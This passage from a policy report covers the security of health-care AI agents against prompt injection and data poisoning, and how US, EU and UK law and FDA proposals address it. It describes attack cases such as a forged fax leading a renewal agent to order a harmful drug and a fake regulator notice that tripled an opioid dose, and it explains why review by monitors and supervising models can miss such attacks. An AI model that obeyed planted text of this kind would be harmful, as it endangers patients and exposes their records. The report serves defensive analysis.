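The reasoning behind the design is still sound, because three of the four layers work even if the model obeys an attacker. The paper calls the fourth the most brittle because it depends on the model following instructions. Each layer has limits. For example, an attacker who controls an agent cannot steal a key that the neighbouring program holds, but can still send requests through that program. The company also used an AI agent to audit the others, and its access to all nine machines made it the most valuable target. The paper suggests replacing it with ordinary scanners, or having one system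 find problems and another fix them.

### Why encryption does not stop an injection

Encryption normally protects data in storage and crossing a network, but a computer has to decrypt the data to work on it. Confidential computing does this in a protected area inside the processor and keeps the data in main memory encrypted, so even the machine's administrator cannot read it. *Securing Generative AI in Healthcare*, by two Google Cloud employees, proposes using this to run an outside company's model on a hospital's patient images, without the hospital having to show the company its data or the company having to reveal its model.

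These protections don't help against a malicious letter, because the model has to read the letter, including the planted text, unencrypted inside the protected area. The hardware can use remote attestation to prove cryptographically that the right program is running on a genuine processor, but the attack works by misleading that same program. The proposal itself classes instructions hidden in patient notes as a failure of application logic.

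Confidential computing blocks a less common form of injection, in which someone with access to the server alters the model's input in memory. The proposal adds access controls, a network boundary and a scan of the model's answers for patient data, which could limit a leak after a successful injection. It includes no tests of the design against attacks.

### Conversation outside, fixed protocol inside

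In December 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared UpDoc, software that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, UpDoc's cloud application has a conversation service and a clinical service. Patients can report their blood glucose, meals, symptoms and insulin use by chat or voice. The software then calculates the next dose from a treatment plan that a clinician has set.

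Neither that summary nor the documents with the clearance letter mention a language model. The company says that UpDoc uses language models to talk to patients, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, infers in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* that the conversational part probably turns what patients say into structured facts and passes these to the fixed protocol.

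The protocol limits the effect of a manipulated conversation. According to the product summary that FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter, each dose change is limited by default to 20% up or down, and the clinician also sets a maximum dose. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. Later updates must keep the dosing logic deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same dose. A fake notice from a regulator, like the one that tripled Doctronic's opioid dose, should therefore not affect the calculation.

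If someone kept reporting falsely high blood glucose, the dose would still rise, and four maximum increases in a row would double it (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). Increases can be as little as three days apart, so this could take less than two weeks unless the dose reached the clinician's maximum first. Readings sent directly from a glucose meter would make the deception harder. The conversation service may also tell the patient her new dose, and it is unclear from the public documents whether a language model could alter the number before she receives it.

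The developer tested UpDoc's cybersecurity under FDA guidance but did no clinical testing, and FDA's documents include no attack success rate. The design suits insulin better than many other treatments because clinicians can write its dose-adjustment rules in advance.

### What a human approval can catch

Human approval makes most sense before an irreversible action, such as sending a chart outside the hospital. Requiring it for every action is less useful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, although they cite no measurements of how often this happens.

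If an agent asks a doctor to approve 150 actions a day and she spends 20 seconds on each, the approvals take 50 minutes. If the software completes unchanged renewals automatically and sends her only 10 exceptions, she can spend five minutes on each in the same time. But the safety of the other 140 then depends on the rules that classify them as unchanged, and an attacker will try to make a malicious request look like an unchanged renewal.

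The approval screen should show the exact order and the text that led to it. The agent's own explanation is a poor substitute because it may repeat the attacker's claims in the practice's usual style. Kearns's altered reports looked like normal ones. Even a careful reviewer can miss an attack spread over several harmless-looking steps, or a forged letter that would have fooled the reviewer even if no agent were involved.

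An FDA discussion paper from August 2026 lists human checkpoints before irreversible actions among the abilities that developers might test, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

### Logs, reversal and work without the agent

A hospital's log should record the text the model read, each tool call, the account that made the call and the name of anyone who approved it. The agent must not be able to edit this log. In *Caging the Agents*, the auditing agent cannot change or delete the log of its own actions. A log can prevent harm only if a person or program monitors it, and a log that contains patients' letters needs as much protection as their charts.

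Rollback can also undo changes to the chart, such as a deleted allergy. As with an agent's memory, reversing individual entries preserves more of the record than restoring an old copy, and finding the entries to reverse is much easier if the agent has its own account. Nobody can recall a leaked chart or a drug the patient has taken. A short delay before prescriptions and messages leave the practice gives staff a chance to cancel them, but slows service.

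Finally, staff must be able to cancel all of an agent's access tokens at once and keep working without it. The record system would still work, but messages and prescription renewals would pile up until staff handled them by hand. A practice that no longer has enough trained staff for this may hesitate to switch off an agent it suspects has been compromised. It can test whether it has enough staff by turning the agent off for a day before there is an emergency.

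### Lost usefulness and cost

Designs that keep untrusted text away from decisions have a drawback in medicine, where outside text often should change the decision. If a cardiologist writes that a patient must stop taking lisinopril, an agent that ignores the letter and renews the drug is dangerous. A fixed plan can handle such a letter only if its designer foresaw it, for example by adding a rule that sends any reported medication change to a doctor. These designs therefore limit agents little on routine tasks such as renewals, but would make them much less useful for unfamiliar cases, where the agent has to work out what is required.

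However, security does not always make an agent less useful. In Kearns's test, the redesign wrote 86.5% of reports correctly when there was no attack, compared with 72.5% for the original. He thinks smaller, clearer tasks may have helped. The median time per report rose by 5 to 72 seconds, depending on the model and the type of report. The cost rose by at most 20% for four of the five models and by 51% for the fifth, from 1.1 to 1.7 cents per report.

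For a small clinic, the main expense is likely to be expertise. Someone has to set up the permissions, write the rules and read the logs, and *Securing Generative AI in Healthcare* states that its own design requires sophisticated technical skills. There seems to be no published estimate of the cost of these controls for a small practice. Most practices would have to buy them as part of a product and rely on the vendor's description. The cheapest controls remove abilities from the agent, such as web search, e-mail to new addresses or permission to order new drugs. A practice can often do without these, and it doesn't need a specialist to decide that.

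### The prescription renewal with these controls

In the invented renewal case, a salesman's fax led an agent to order diclofenac for a patient who takes lisinopril. A practice with better controls could handle the same request like this:

1. The patient's message arrives. A model without tools reads it and selects lisinopril from the list of drugs she already takes. It can return only an item from that list.
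2. The practice's software starts a fixed renewal procedure, so no model chooses the steps. It issues a ten-minute token for this patient to the agent's own account.
3. Another model without tools reads the pain clinic's letter. It can only answer yes or no to the question of whether the letter mentions starting, stopping or changing a drug. It answers yes because of the diclofenac, and the software sends the letter and the renewal to a doctor.
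4. The doctor sees the original fax, marked as unverified, next to the kidney results and the current prescription. She can call the pain clinic on the number the practice already has.
5. If she approves the lisinopril, the rule checker confirms that the drug, dose and pharmacy match the existing prescription. The software then sends the renewal and records each step.

If the planted text makes the second model answer no, the software skips the doctor and goes to the rule checker. The checker reads the blood results directly from the laboratory system and applies the practice's limits. It may renew the lisinopril, but the procedure has no step that could order diclofenac or send anything to the salesman's pharmacy.

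The salesman can still fool the doctor with a convincing forgery, as he could before the practice had an agent. He can also cause delays, because every letter that mentions a change of medication now waits for a person. The patient's lisinopril runs out on Friday, so the practice has to make sure a doctor sees her request before then.

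## What do existing laws already require?

The legal duties that apply to a health AI agent depend mostly on whether it counts as a medical device and who holds the patient data it reads, and much less on how easily an attacker could mislead it. In the US, medical device law covers a simple program that calculates a patient's insulin dose but may not cover a scheduling agent with access to every chart in a hospital.

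### When an agent is a medical device

US law treats a product as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Congress narrowed this definition for software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and the Act's exclusions cover much of what agents now do in hospitals.

Administrative software is the clearest exclusion from the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Step 2*, a page in an online guide for software developers, quotes the exclusion, which includes appointment schedules, claims and billing information. An agent that only books appointments or prepares insurance claims is therefore unlikely to be a device, no matter how much of the patient's chart it can read.

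Scribes may qualify for a separate exclusion for electronic patient records. According to FDA, a product must meet every condition of this exclusion. One condition is that health-care professionals, or people they supervise, create, store, transfer or review the records. Another is that the maker does not intend the software to interpret or analyse records to diagnose or treat a condition, according to Healthcare IT News' *FDA amends 8 classification regs in response to Cures Act*.

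A scribe has a good claim to this exclusion if it drafts a note from what the doctor said, for the doctor to check, but not if it suggests a diagnosis nobody mentioned. The boundary is easy to cross because summarising a consultation already involves some interpretation. Heidi's scribe crossed it after researchers removed its restrictions.

Software that advises clinicians has its own test. Under FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency reissued on 29 January, such software is not a device if it meets all four of these conditions:

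1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from a laboratory test or a sensor.
2. It works with medical information such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It makes recommendations to a health-care professional and does not replace that person's judgement.
4. The professional can review the basis for each recommendation and need not rely mainly on the software.

Small differences can change whether FDA's device rules apply to software. Software that analyses a stream of readings from a glucose monitor is a device because the stream counts as a pattern, whereas a single glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information. FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that recommends one specific antibiotic to a doctor, if only one is clinically appropriate. It would enforce them if the same software also analysed laboratory signals to diagnose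 the infection. Urgency also matters, because a clinician in a hurry has little time to check a recommendation and is more likely to accept it.

Software that advises patients or their caregivers, rather than professionals, is a device. FDA's example is a program that calculates a diabetic patient's mealtime insulin from what she eats, her blood glucose and her planned exercise. However, ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* (2026) reports that FDA has kept its policy of not enforcing its rules against low-risk wellness products. To benefit from this policy, companies should limit their claims to general wellness and avoid specific diseases, according to Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA’s 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). A consumer agent that coaches people on sleep can probably meet that condition, but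 one that reads a user's kidney results and suggests changing her medication cannot.

None of FDA's examples is a scribe, a chatbot or an agent that acts without waiting for a clinician. When the prescription renewal agent files an order by itself, it is not making a recommendation to a professional, so the exclusion for decision support does not apply. Its vendor could argue that a renewal is administrative because a doctor has already chosen the drug. But the agent also decides whether the patient's blood results allow the renewal, which looks like a decision about treatment. FDA would probably have the better argument, but its guidance does not settle the question and is not legally binding.

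These conditions help only a little against attacks, which they were not designed to stop. FDA recommends that decision-support software alert the clinician to missing, corrupted or unexpected data, but the salesman's forged letter from the pain clinic would look like none of these. A doctor who reviewed the basis for the software's recommendation would find that the letter supported it. More usefully, FDA treats software as a device if it bases a specific diagnosis on information that nobody can trace to accepted sources. An agent that diagnoses from whatever it finds on the open web may therefore come under device law, including its security rules.

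### Section 524B

The main US security law for such products is section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which applies to cyber devices. The U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* defines these as devices that include software, can connect to the internet and have technological features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats. Almost any agent that counts as a device would qualify, because it needs a connection to reach the record system or the model.

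A company that asks FDA to authorise a cyber device has to provide:

- **A vulnerability plan.** The company explains how it will find and fix weaknesses after the product goes on sale, and how it will handle reports from outside researchers.
- **Secure design and maintenance.** Its processes must give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure. It must issue patches on a regular schedule, and as soon as possible for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks.
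- **A software bill of materials.** This is a list of the product's software components, including commercial and open-source ones.

Section 524B is worded broadly enough to cover AI, data poisoning and prompt injection, although it names none of them. Its duty to patch suits ordinary flaws better than prompt injection, which no known update removes completely. The law requires patches for "known unacceptable vulnerabilities" but does not define "unacceptable", so manufacturers and FDA have to decide how much risk from prompt injection is acceptable in a product.

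The bill of materials has a similar limit. If researchers discover a flaw in a common piece of software, a hospital can check the list to see whether its agent uses that software. The list would not reveal 250 poisoned documents in a model's training data, because documents are not software components. The statute also does not specify whether a model's weights count as a component.

The duty to handle outside reports is more directly useful. It is meant to prevent failures like Doctronic's handling of Mindgard's report.

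Section 524B applies only when a company submits one of the types of application listed in the law. Makers of low-risk devices that need no application therefore do not have to meet its requirements. In practice, neither do makers of products for which FDA has chosen not to enforce its rules. The section took effect in March 2023 and does not by itself cover devices that FDA authorised earlier, although FDA keeps its general authority over their safety.

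### FDA's cybersecurity guidance

FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) sets out what the agency wants to see in an application. FDA issued it on 3 February to replace the June 2025 version. According to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026), FDA used a procedure for minor changes, to align the text with new rules on manufacturers' quality systems. The guidance is not binding, but it covers every device with relevant software, including those that need no application.

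FDA explicitly applies its security objectives to devices that contain AI. These objectives include confidentiality, availability, proper authorisation and authenticity, which FDA takes to include integrity. FDA does not name data poisoning or prompt injection in its advice on risk management and security architecture, but a manufacturer that followed this advice carefully would have to consider both.

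FDA recommends a threat model, which is a systematic account of how someone could attack the product and what would stop them. It should cover the whole connected system and state its assumptions. For example, FDA advises manufacturers to assume that an adversary controls the hospital's network and can alter the data passing through it. For an agent, the natural equivalent is to assume that an adversary has written some of the letters it reads.

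The agency also wants manufacturers to assess how exploitable a weakness is, rather than estimate the likelihood of a cyber incident, which it says can't be done from past data or a model. On this view, a manufacturer could not dismiss prompt injection just because only 0.2% of single attempts succeeded in a developer's test. If a hired tester gets past the defences, FDA expects that real attackers will find doing so easier as the product ages.

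FDA accepts that no device can be completely secure. If the design only partly deals with a known weakness, the manufacturer should treat that weakness as a foreseeable risk and consider further controls. The manufacturer may also pass some of the risk to the user, provided it explains the risk fully. This approach is realistic for a flaw that nobody can remove, but it could leave a small clinic responsible for a risk it cannot control.

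FDA also recommends that manufacturers describe how their system would prevent or respond to an attack that could harm many patients at once. It warns that someone could hack a non-device function to perform a device function. For example, if a product both books appointments and adjusts insulin doses, the booking function alone would not be a device, but the manufacturer should still consider whether an attacker could use it to reach the dosing function. FDA does not apply this scrutiny to a product that only books appointments.

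FDA's guidance is hard to apply to rented language models. FDA wants manufacturers to assess the security of all third-party software, keep control of its source code where they can and plan for when its supplier stops supporting it. A company that rents a model usually cannot inspect it or keep a copy. It can plan to replace the model, but it would then have to repeat its security tests on the new one.

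FDA also asks manufacturers to track the share of known vulnerabilities they have patched and how long each patch took. These figures could be misleading for prompt injection. A manufacturer might count each successful attack text as a separate vulnerability and add a filter that blocks those exact texts. It could then report that it had patched every vulnerability, even though a slightly reworded attack would still work.

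FDA has addressed the subject more directly in nonbinding documents. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices names data poisoning. Its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI sets no new requirements, according to Mondaq (2026).

### A report on machine learning and cybersecurity

The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a standards body, has published more specialised advice in its report CR515:2025, which covers cybersecurity considerations unique to devices that use machine learning. AAMI (2026) announced in March that FDA had added the report to its database of recognised standards.

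The report covers threats that arise during data collection, design, deployment, use and maintenance. Poisoned training data would fall under data collection, and a planted letter under use. AAMI's announcement mentions neither attack, so it does not show whether the report covers them in detail.

The report is voluntary, even though FDA recognizes it. A manufacturer can cite it in an application as evidence of good practice or choose another approach. AAMI published it as a consensus report, a short format for urgent topics, because a full standard would have taken longer. Hospitals should therefore not treat a vendor's claim to follow CR515 as proof that its agent passed a particular attack test.

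### The HIPAA Security Rule

Many agents that are not medical devices must still meet the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). The rule protects electronic patient data and applies to insurers, nearly all hospitals and clinics, and the companies that handle patient data for them, called business associates. A vendor whose scribe or scheduling agent processes a hospital's records is normally a business associate, so it needs a contract with the hospital and must comply with the rule itself.

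The general duties in the HIPAA Security Rule apply to AI agents, although the rule dates from 2003 and doesn't mention AI, prompt injection or data poisoning. An organisation must analyse the risks to its patient data and protect the data against threats it can reasonably anticipate. It must also limit access to people and software programs with the right to it, record activity in its systems, and guard records against improper alteration. The last duty applies when a forged letter causes an agent to delete a penicillin allergy from a patient's record, even if no data leaves the hospital.

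After so many published tests, a hospital would struggle to argue that it could not have anticipated prompt injection. It has much more freedom in how it responds, because the rule lets organisations take their size, resources and costs into account and does not specify which controls are enough for an agent. A hospital could record the risk, buy a detector that a determined attacker can beat, and fairly argue that it had complied. The rule's provisions on malicious software cover programs such as viruses, so they do not apply to a letter with planted text.

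The Security Rule leaves another gap when a reference library is poisoned, because the rule protects patients' records and a library of drug doses contains none. Someone who changed a dose in the library would not alter any protected data until the agent copied the error into a chart.

HIPAA also requires organisations to notify patients of a breach without unreasonable delay, and no later than 60 days after discovering it. This duty applies when someone obtains, uses or discloses data without permission in a way that compromises it. That clearly covers a stolen chart, but it is less clear whether it covers a false entry that exposed no data.

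In January 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed a stricter Security Rule, which it has not finalised. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the government's regulatory agenda now classes the update as a "long-term action" and has moved the projected final decision from May 2026 to July 2027. Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) says that these dates are planning estimates and that organisations have to follow the existing rule in the meantime.

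Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) notes that the description of the update is unchanged and reads the new date as a sign that HHS has not abandoned the update. Even if HHS meets that date, organisations would have until early 2028 to comply, because the proposal gives them 240 days after publication.

HIPAA generally does not cover records that patients upload to a consumer health agent themselves, because the company behind the agent is usually neither their health-care provider nor working for one. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires many such companies to notify their users of a breach, but that rule sets no security standard. The FTC can also take action against companies whose security practices are unfair or deceptive, but it usually does so after something has gone wrong.

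### European Union

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws that names data poisoning. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, output or performance. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against several kinds of attack:

- **Data poisoning**, which the article describes as manipulation of the training data set.
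- **Model poisoning**, which means manipulation of ready-made components that developers use in training.
- **Misleading inputs**, or "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".
- **Attacks on confidentiality.**

A letter with planted text fits the article's description of a misleading input, although the article does not use the term prompt injection. A false document in a retrieval library may also count as a misleading input once the agent reads it, but it is not data poisoning in the sense of the Act because it is not part of the training data. The article may not cover a patient who types an injection into a chat, because she is an authorised user and not an unauthorised third party. The article covers agent memory only in part, by requiring developers of systems that continue to learn in use to reduce the risk that biased output influences later input.

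Under the EU AI Act, an AI system that is a medical device is high-risk if an independent body has to assess it before it goes on sale. The EU's Medical Device Regulation generally requires this assessment for software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. A dosing agent would therefore be high-risk, while a scheduling agent normally would not. An agent that ranks emergency patients by urgency is also high-risk, even if it is not a medical device, because the AI Act includes that use in a separate list.

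These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. Systems on the separate list must comply from 2 December 2027. AI in regulated products, including medical devices, must comply from 2 August 2028, a year later than in the original Act. A product already on the market by then comes under the high-risk duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so a hospital could use an older agent for years without the protection of Article 15. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act in which Article 15 would not apply to them directly.

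Once the duties apply, hospitals will also have to assign trained people to oversee a high-risk system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. After a prompt injection, these logs would be most useful if they included the text the agent had read.

The Medical Device Regulation already applies, and the Omnibus did not delay it. Manufacturers must develop software according to the state of the art, with information security as part of risk management. They must specify the security measures the software needs to run as intended. They must also protect devices, as far as possible, against unauthorised access that could stop them from working properly.

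The regulation mentions neither prompt injection nor data poisoning, and its emphasis on unauthorised access leaves out much of the problem. The salesman, for instance, never broke into the practice's system. The duty to manage risk according to the state of the art is a better basis for requiring protection against prompt injection, especially now that so much research describes it.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers agents that process patients' data, whether or not they are medical devices. Organisations have to secure the data in proportion to the risk and generally have to report a breach to the authorities within 72 hours of learning about it. The GDPR's definition of a breach, unlike HIPAA's, expressly includes the unlawful alteration of data, so deleting an allergy from a patient's chart can be reportable even if no outsider saw the chart.

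### United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. In Great Britain, medical devices come under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on older EU directives and mention neither prompt injection nor data poisoning. These regulations let the makers of many software devices assess their own products, without an independent body. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device regulation. The UK GDPR imposes much the same duties on security and breaches as the EU's.

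In the National Health Service (NHS), clinical safety standards require suppliers and NHS organisations to identify hazards from health software and record how they control them. An agent that orders the wrong drug because of a planted letter is the kind of hazard these standards cover, although they do not prescribe a test for it. Organisations with access to NHS patient data also complete a yearly assessment of their data security.

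Britain treats AI scribes more strictly than the US does. NHS England said in April 2025 guidance that a scribe that uses generative AI to summarise consultations is likely to be a medical device. The same product could therefore need registration as a device in Britain but no FDA review in the US. Registration would not prove that the product can resist an attack, because manufacturers can self-certify that products in the lowest risk class meet the rules.

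### Four agents and the rules that reach them

The table applies these rules to four typical products. The scribe drafts notes for a doctor to check and suggests no diagnoses. The scheduling agent books appointments for a hospital and can read its charts. The dosing agent adjusts insulin for a clinic's patients, as UpDoc does. The consumer health agent reads records that users upload, advises them about their illnesses, and has no link to their doctors.

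| Agent | US device law | HIPAA Security Rule | EU | UK | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe | Probably not a device | Applies | GDPR; device law if its purpose is medical | UK GDPR and NHS standards; probably a device if it summarises | No US security review before sale |
| Scheduling agent | Not a device | Applies | GDPR | UK GDPR and NHS standards | Broad access to charts, but no required test against planted text |
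| Dosing agent | Device; section 524B applies when its maker seeks FDA authorisation | Applies | Device law and GDPR now; Article 15 from 2 August 2028 | Device law, UK GDPR and NHS standards | Section 524B does not name either attack, and Article 15 does not apply yet |
| Consumer health agent | Device if it advises on treatment, but FDA may not enforce its rules | Usually does not apply | GDPR; device law and later Article 15 if its purpose is medical | UK GDPR; device law if its purpose is medical | In the US, possibly no security check until after a breach |

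## What new security requirements could regulators set?

FDA came closest to a specific test for prompt injection on 18 August 2026, when it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper asks 26 questions, which the public had until 19 October to answer. It is neither guidance nor a proposal. FDA states that the paper does not set out expectations about evidence, even proposed ones, and leaves open whether its ideas fit the agency's existing legal powers.

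### FDA's risk grid

FDA suggests scoring each function of a product on two scales. The first measures how independently the function acts. The lowest level is software that only gives information, such as a patient's risk of heart disease. The next levels, in order, are software that steers the user towards a particular action, software that acts under a clinician's supervision, and software that acts alone. The second scale measures how much harm a wrong output could do, from limited to severe. The higher a product scores, the more evidence FDA might want.

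In FDA's examples, reported by Innolitics, advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy scores low, while advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care scores high, although it is only information. FDA would also score an agent that independently prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat lower than one that independently starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. FDA would judge how strongly software directs the user by what it does, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the score. Software for patients may need stricter controls because patients are less able to recognise a mistake, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

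The hypothetical renewal agent would be at the top of the first scale because it files orders without supervision. The grid is less useful for data theft because both scales concern wrong outputs, and an agent that answers every question correctly can still send a patient's chart to a stranger. The scales also don't count how many outsiders can send text that the agent will read, so an agent that reads only laboratory values could have the same score as one that reads every incoming fax.

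Companies would also struggle to work out what a score means for them. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that FDA does not say which functions count as devices, how much testing each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing classes of medical device.

### The proposed benchmark tests

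FDA is considering an assessment loosely modelled on how doctors qualify, with laboratory tests first and supervised practice afterwards. The tests would cover up to ten elements, depending on the product. FDA would want companies to test the product as they intend to sell it, not just the language model inside it. This would avoid a weakness of developers' system cards, which cannot show how a model behaves with a particular hospital's tools and instructions.

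Four of the ten elements relate most directly to attacks. The middle column of the table follows Innolitics' account of them, and the last column is an inference about what a product could still accept after passing the test.

| Element | What FDA would probe | What might still get through |
|---|---|---|
| S.2, scope and boundaries | Adversarial prompting, prompt injection, emotional manipulation, long chats that drift off the permitted subject | A planted request for an ordinary drug, which is within a renewal agent's subject |
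| S.3, uncertainty | False confidence about contested or outdated information | An invented expert consensus that looks current |
| E.3, quantities | Doses adjusted for weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values | A false value that is plausible |
| A.1, agents | Planning within safety limits, recognising tool errors, human checkpoints before irreversible actions | A tool result that is false but has the normal format |

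Under S.2, a product also fails if it refuses too much, so a company could not pass by building an agent that ignores every outside letter, including the cardiologist's instruction to stop a drug.

A larger problem is that benchmarks are reusable. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, describes them as well-defined tests and datasets that measure performance at one point in time. A fixed test works for drug interactions, which don't change between tests, but attackers change their methods. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attackers got past most of the defences that had done well against fixed attacks. According to Innolitics, FDA acknowledges that models may have seen public benchmarks during training. A company that had seen a prompt injection test could also block the exact texts in it.

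After the laboratory tests, FDA might ask for evidence from more realistic use. It lists five methods: running the product on past patients' data, running it in a clinic with its outputs hidden from staff (shadow deployment), using actors as patients, having clinicians judge real cases, and conducting a prospective study. None of these necessarily includes a simulated attack, but shadow deployment would suit one because testers could add forged letters to the agent's input without any risk that someone would act on the result.

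### Monitoring after release

FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the company monitors it closely afterwards. Companies might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of outputs, and watch for a gradual decline in performance. Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, strongly supports this approach because testing before release is expensive and covers only one version of a product. Its clients would save money under this approach. Lenz notes that FDA endorsed a similar approach for other devices years ago but has been reluctant to use it in practice.

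For ordinary errors the argument is good, since a model that misreads one potassium result in 500 will reveal this in a large enough sample. Deliberate attacks are rarer and aimed at particular patients. Suppose an attacker alters five orders in a year and clinicians review a random 1% of all orders. The chance that they see even one of the five is about 5%:

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049

Reviewers would have to check about 13% of all orders to have an even chance of catching at least one of the five bad ones. Five bad orders would also be too few to noticeably change average performance. The FDA asks whether supervisory AI agents could do some of the monitoring, which would make it practical to check every order. But a supervisor that reads the same forged letter may also fail to detect the forgery. In the cancer-image experiment, adding a second copy of the model did not help.

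Monitoring would still be useful against attacks invented after the product went on sale. Testing before release and monitoring afterwards find different weaknesses, so reducing the testing is harder to justify for security than for accuracy.

### Foundation models and agents

Most companies that sell health AI agents rent a foundation model, a general-purpose model on which others build products. FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily submit confidential files about their models. A device maker could then, with permission, refer to a file instead of obtaining the information itself. According to Innolitics, FDA would like the files to cover where the training data came from, known failures in health care, safeguards, whether audit logs are available, and commitments to announce updates. A file would not mean that FDA had approved the model, and the device maker would still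 have to prove that its own product works. FDA concedes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the files useful.

FDA says that some AI agents are medical devices and others are not, and that agents may carry risks of their own. Covington reports that FDA proposes no separate framework for them. FDA does ask whether they need additional evaluation and oversight.

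### The comments

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that they came from patients, health-care providers and device companies.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues for flexible rules. The Chamber is a business federation whose members include device makers and developers of foundation models. It supports using the two-scale grid to decide how much evidence a product needs, but does not want the grid to become a new system for classifying devices. It warns that rules that are too strict or too lax could delay patients' access to useful tools, discourage investment and help foreign competitors. It asks for objective criteria with worked examples, so that two reviewers would score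 the same product alike. It would also replace FDA's broad idea of "competency" with tests of the specific tasks a product performs.

The Chamber particularly objects to sharp boundaries on the grid, because companies might design products to fall just inside an easier category. This is a security risk, because a company could add an approval button to an autonomous agent and have it reclassified in the lower "supervised" category, even if the doctor who clicks the button has no time to read the order. The Chamber argues that the score should reflect whether a person reviews the output before it affects the patient, and how qualified that person is. The same logic suggests that the score should also reflect whether the reviewer can recognise a deception.

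Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups asked FDA to hold developers responsible for a product's safety and performance, because the people who make these tools are best equipped to evaluate them. Provider groups have an interest in this, since their members would otherwise carry more of the liability. But they have a strong case on prompt injection, because a doctor cannot test an agent against a thousand attacks before using it, and a hospital that rents one usually cannot see its instructions or retrain its model.

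### What FDA and Congress may do next

On 1 October, FDA listed its guidance priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI, the only new draft on the list, and to finalise its January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices, which mentions data poisoning. FDA is taking comments on these priorities until 30 November. Rick Abramson, director of FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, has said the agency aims to issue formal guidance on generative AI in general and on narrower subjects, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

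A place on the list does not guarantee quick results. Covington notes that FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came only years later. In the meantime, FDA made policy through decisions on individual products, and this may happen again. In 2026 it gave Breakthrough status to at least two generative products that draft reports on chest X-rays. This status brings closer contact with reviewers but no permission to sell.

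Sources disagree on whether FDA has authorised a device that uses generative AI. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, while Innolitics counts the insulin software UpDoc as one that does. They may disagree because FDA's public documents on UpDoc do not mention a language model.

Lawyers and consultants disagree about whether FDA needs new powers. Lenz thinks that the ideas for testing before release fit existing procedures and that only monitoring after release may require new authority. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* concludes that the whole approach would almost certainly require changes in the law. Lenz's view seems more plausible for security tests, because section 524B already lets FDA demand reasonable assurance that a cyber device is secure.

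Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate's health committee, has released a discussion draft of the PATIENT AI Act. According to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*, it would specify which AI products come under FDA and which under the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). It would also let FDA review software changes on a rolling basis. The public can comment until 1 December. If the final text gave ONC power over the security of scheduling agents, it could close the largest gap in current US law, but the committee's description includes no such commitment.

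Several bodies have addressed agents outside device law. In 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and partner agencies issued guidance on agentic AI. The Health Sector Coordinating Council, an industry group that works with the government on protecting health care, has a guide for the health sector, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on agent security. Such guidance is voluntary, but a hospital can write parts of it into a contract with a vendor.

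### Licences for clinical AI

According to Innolitics, FDA drew its comparison with doctors partly from academic proposals, including a framework for licensing clinical AI that Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel published in the medical journal *JAMA*. FDA itself has not proposed a licence. The idea is appealing because clinical AI, like a doctor, cannot be tested on every possible patient. With doctors, examiners sample their knowledge, supervisors watch their first years of practice, and a licensing board can act on later complaints.

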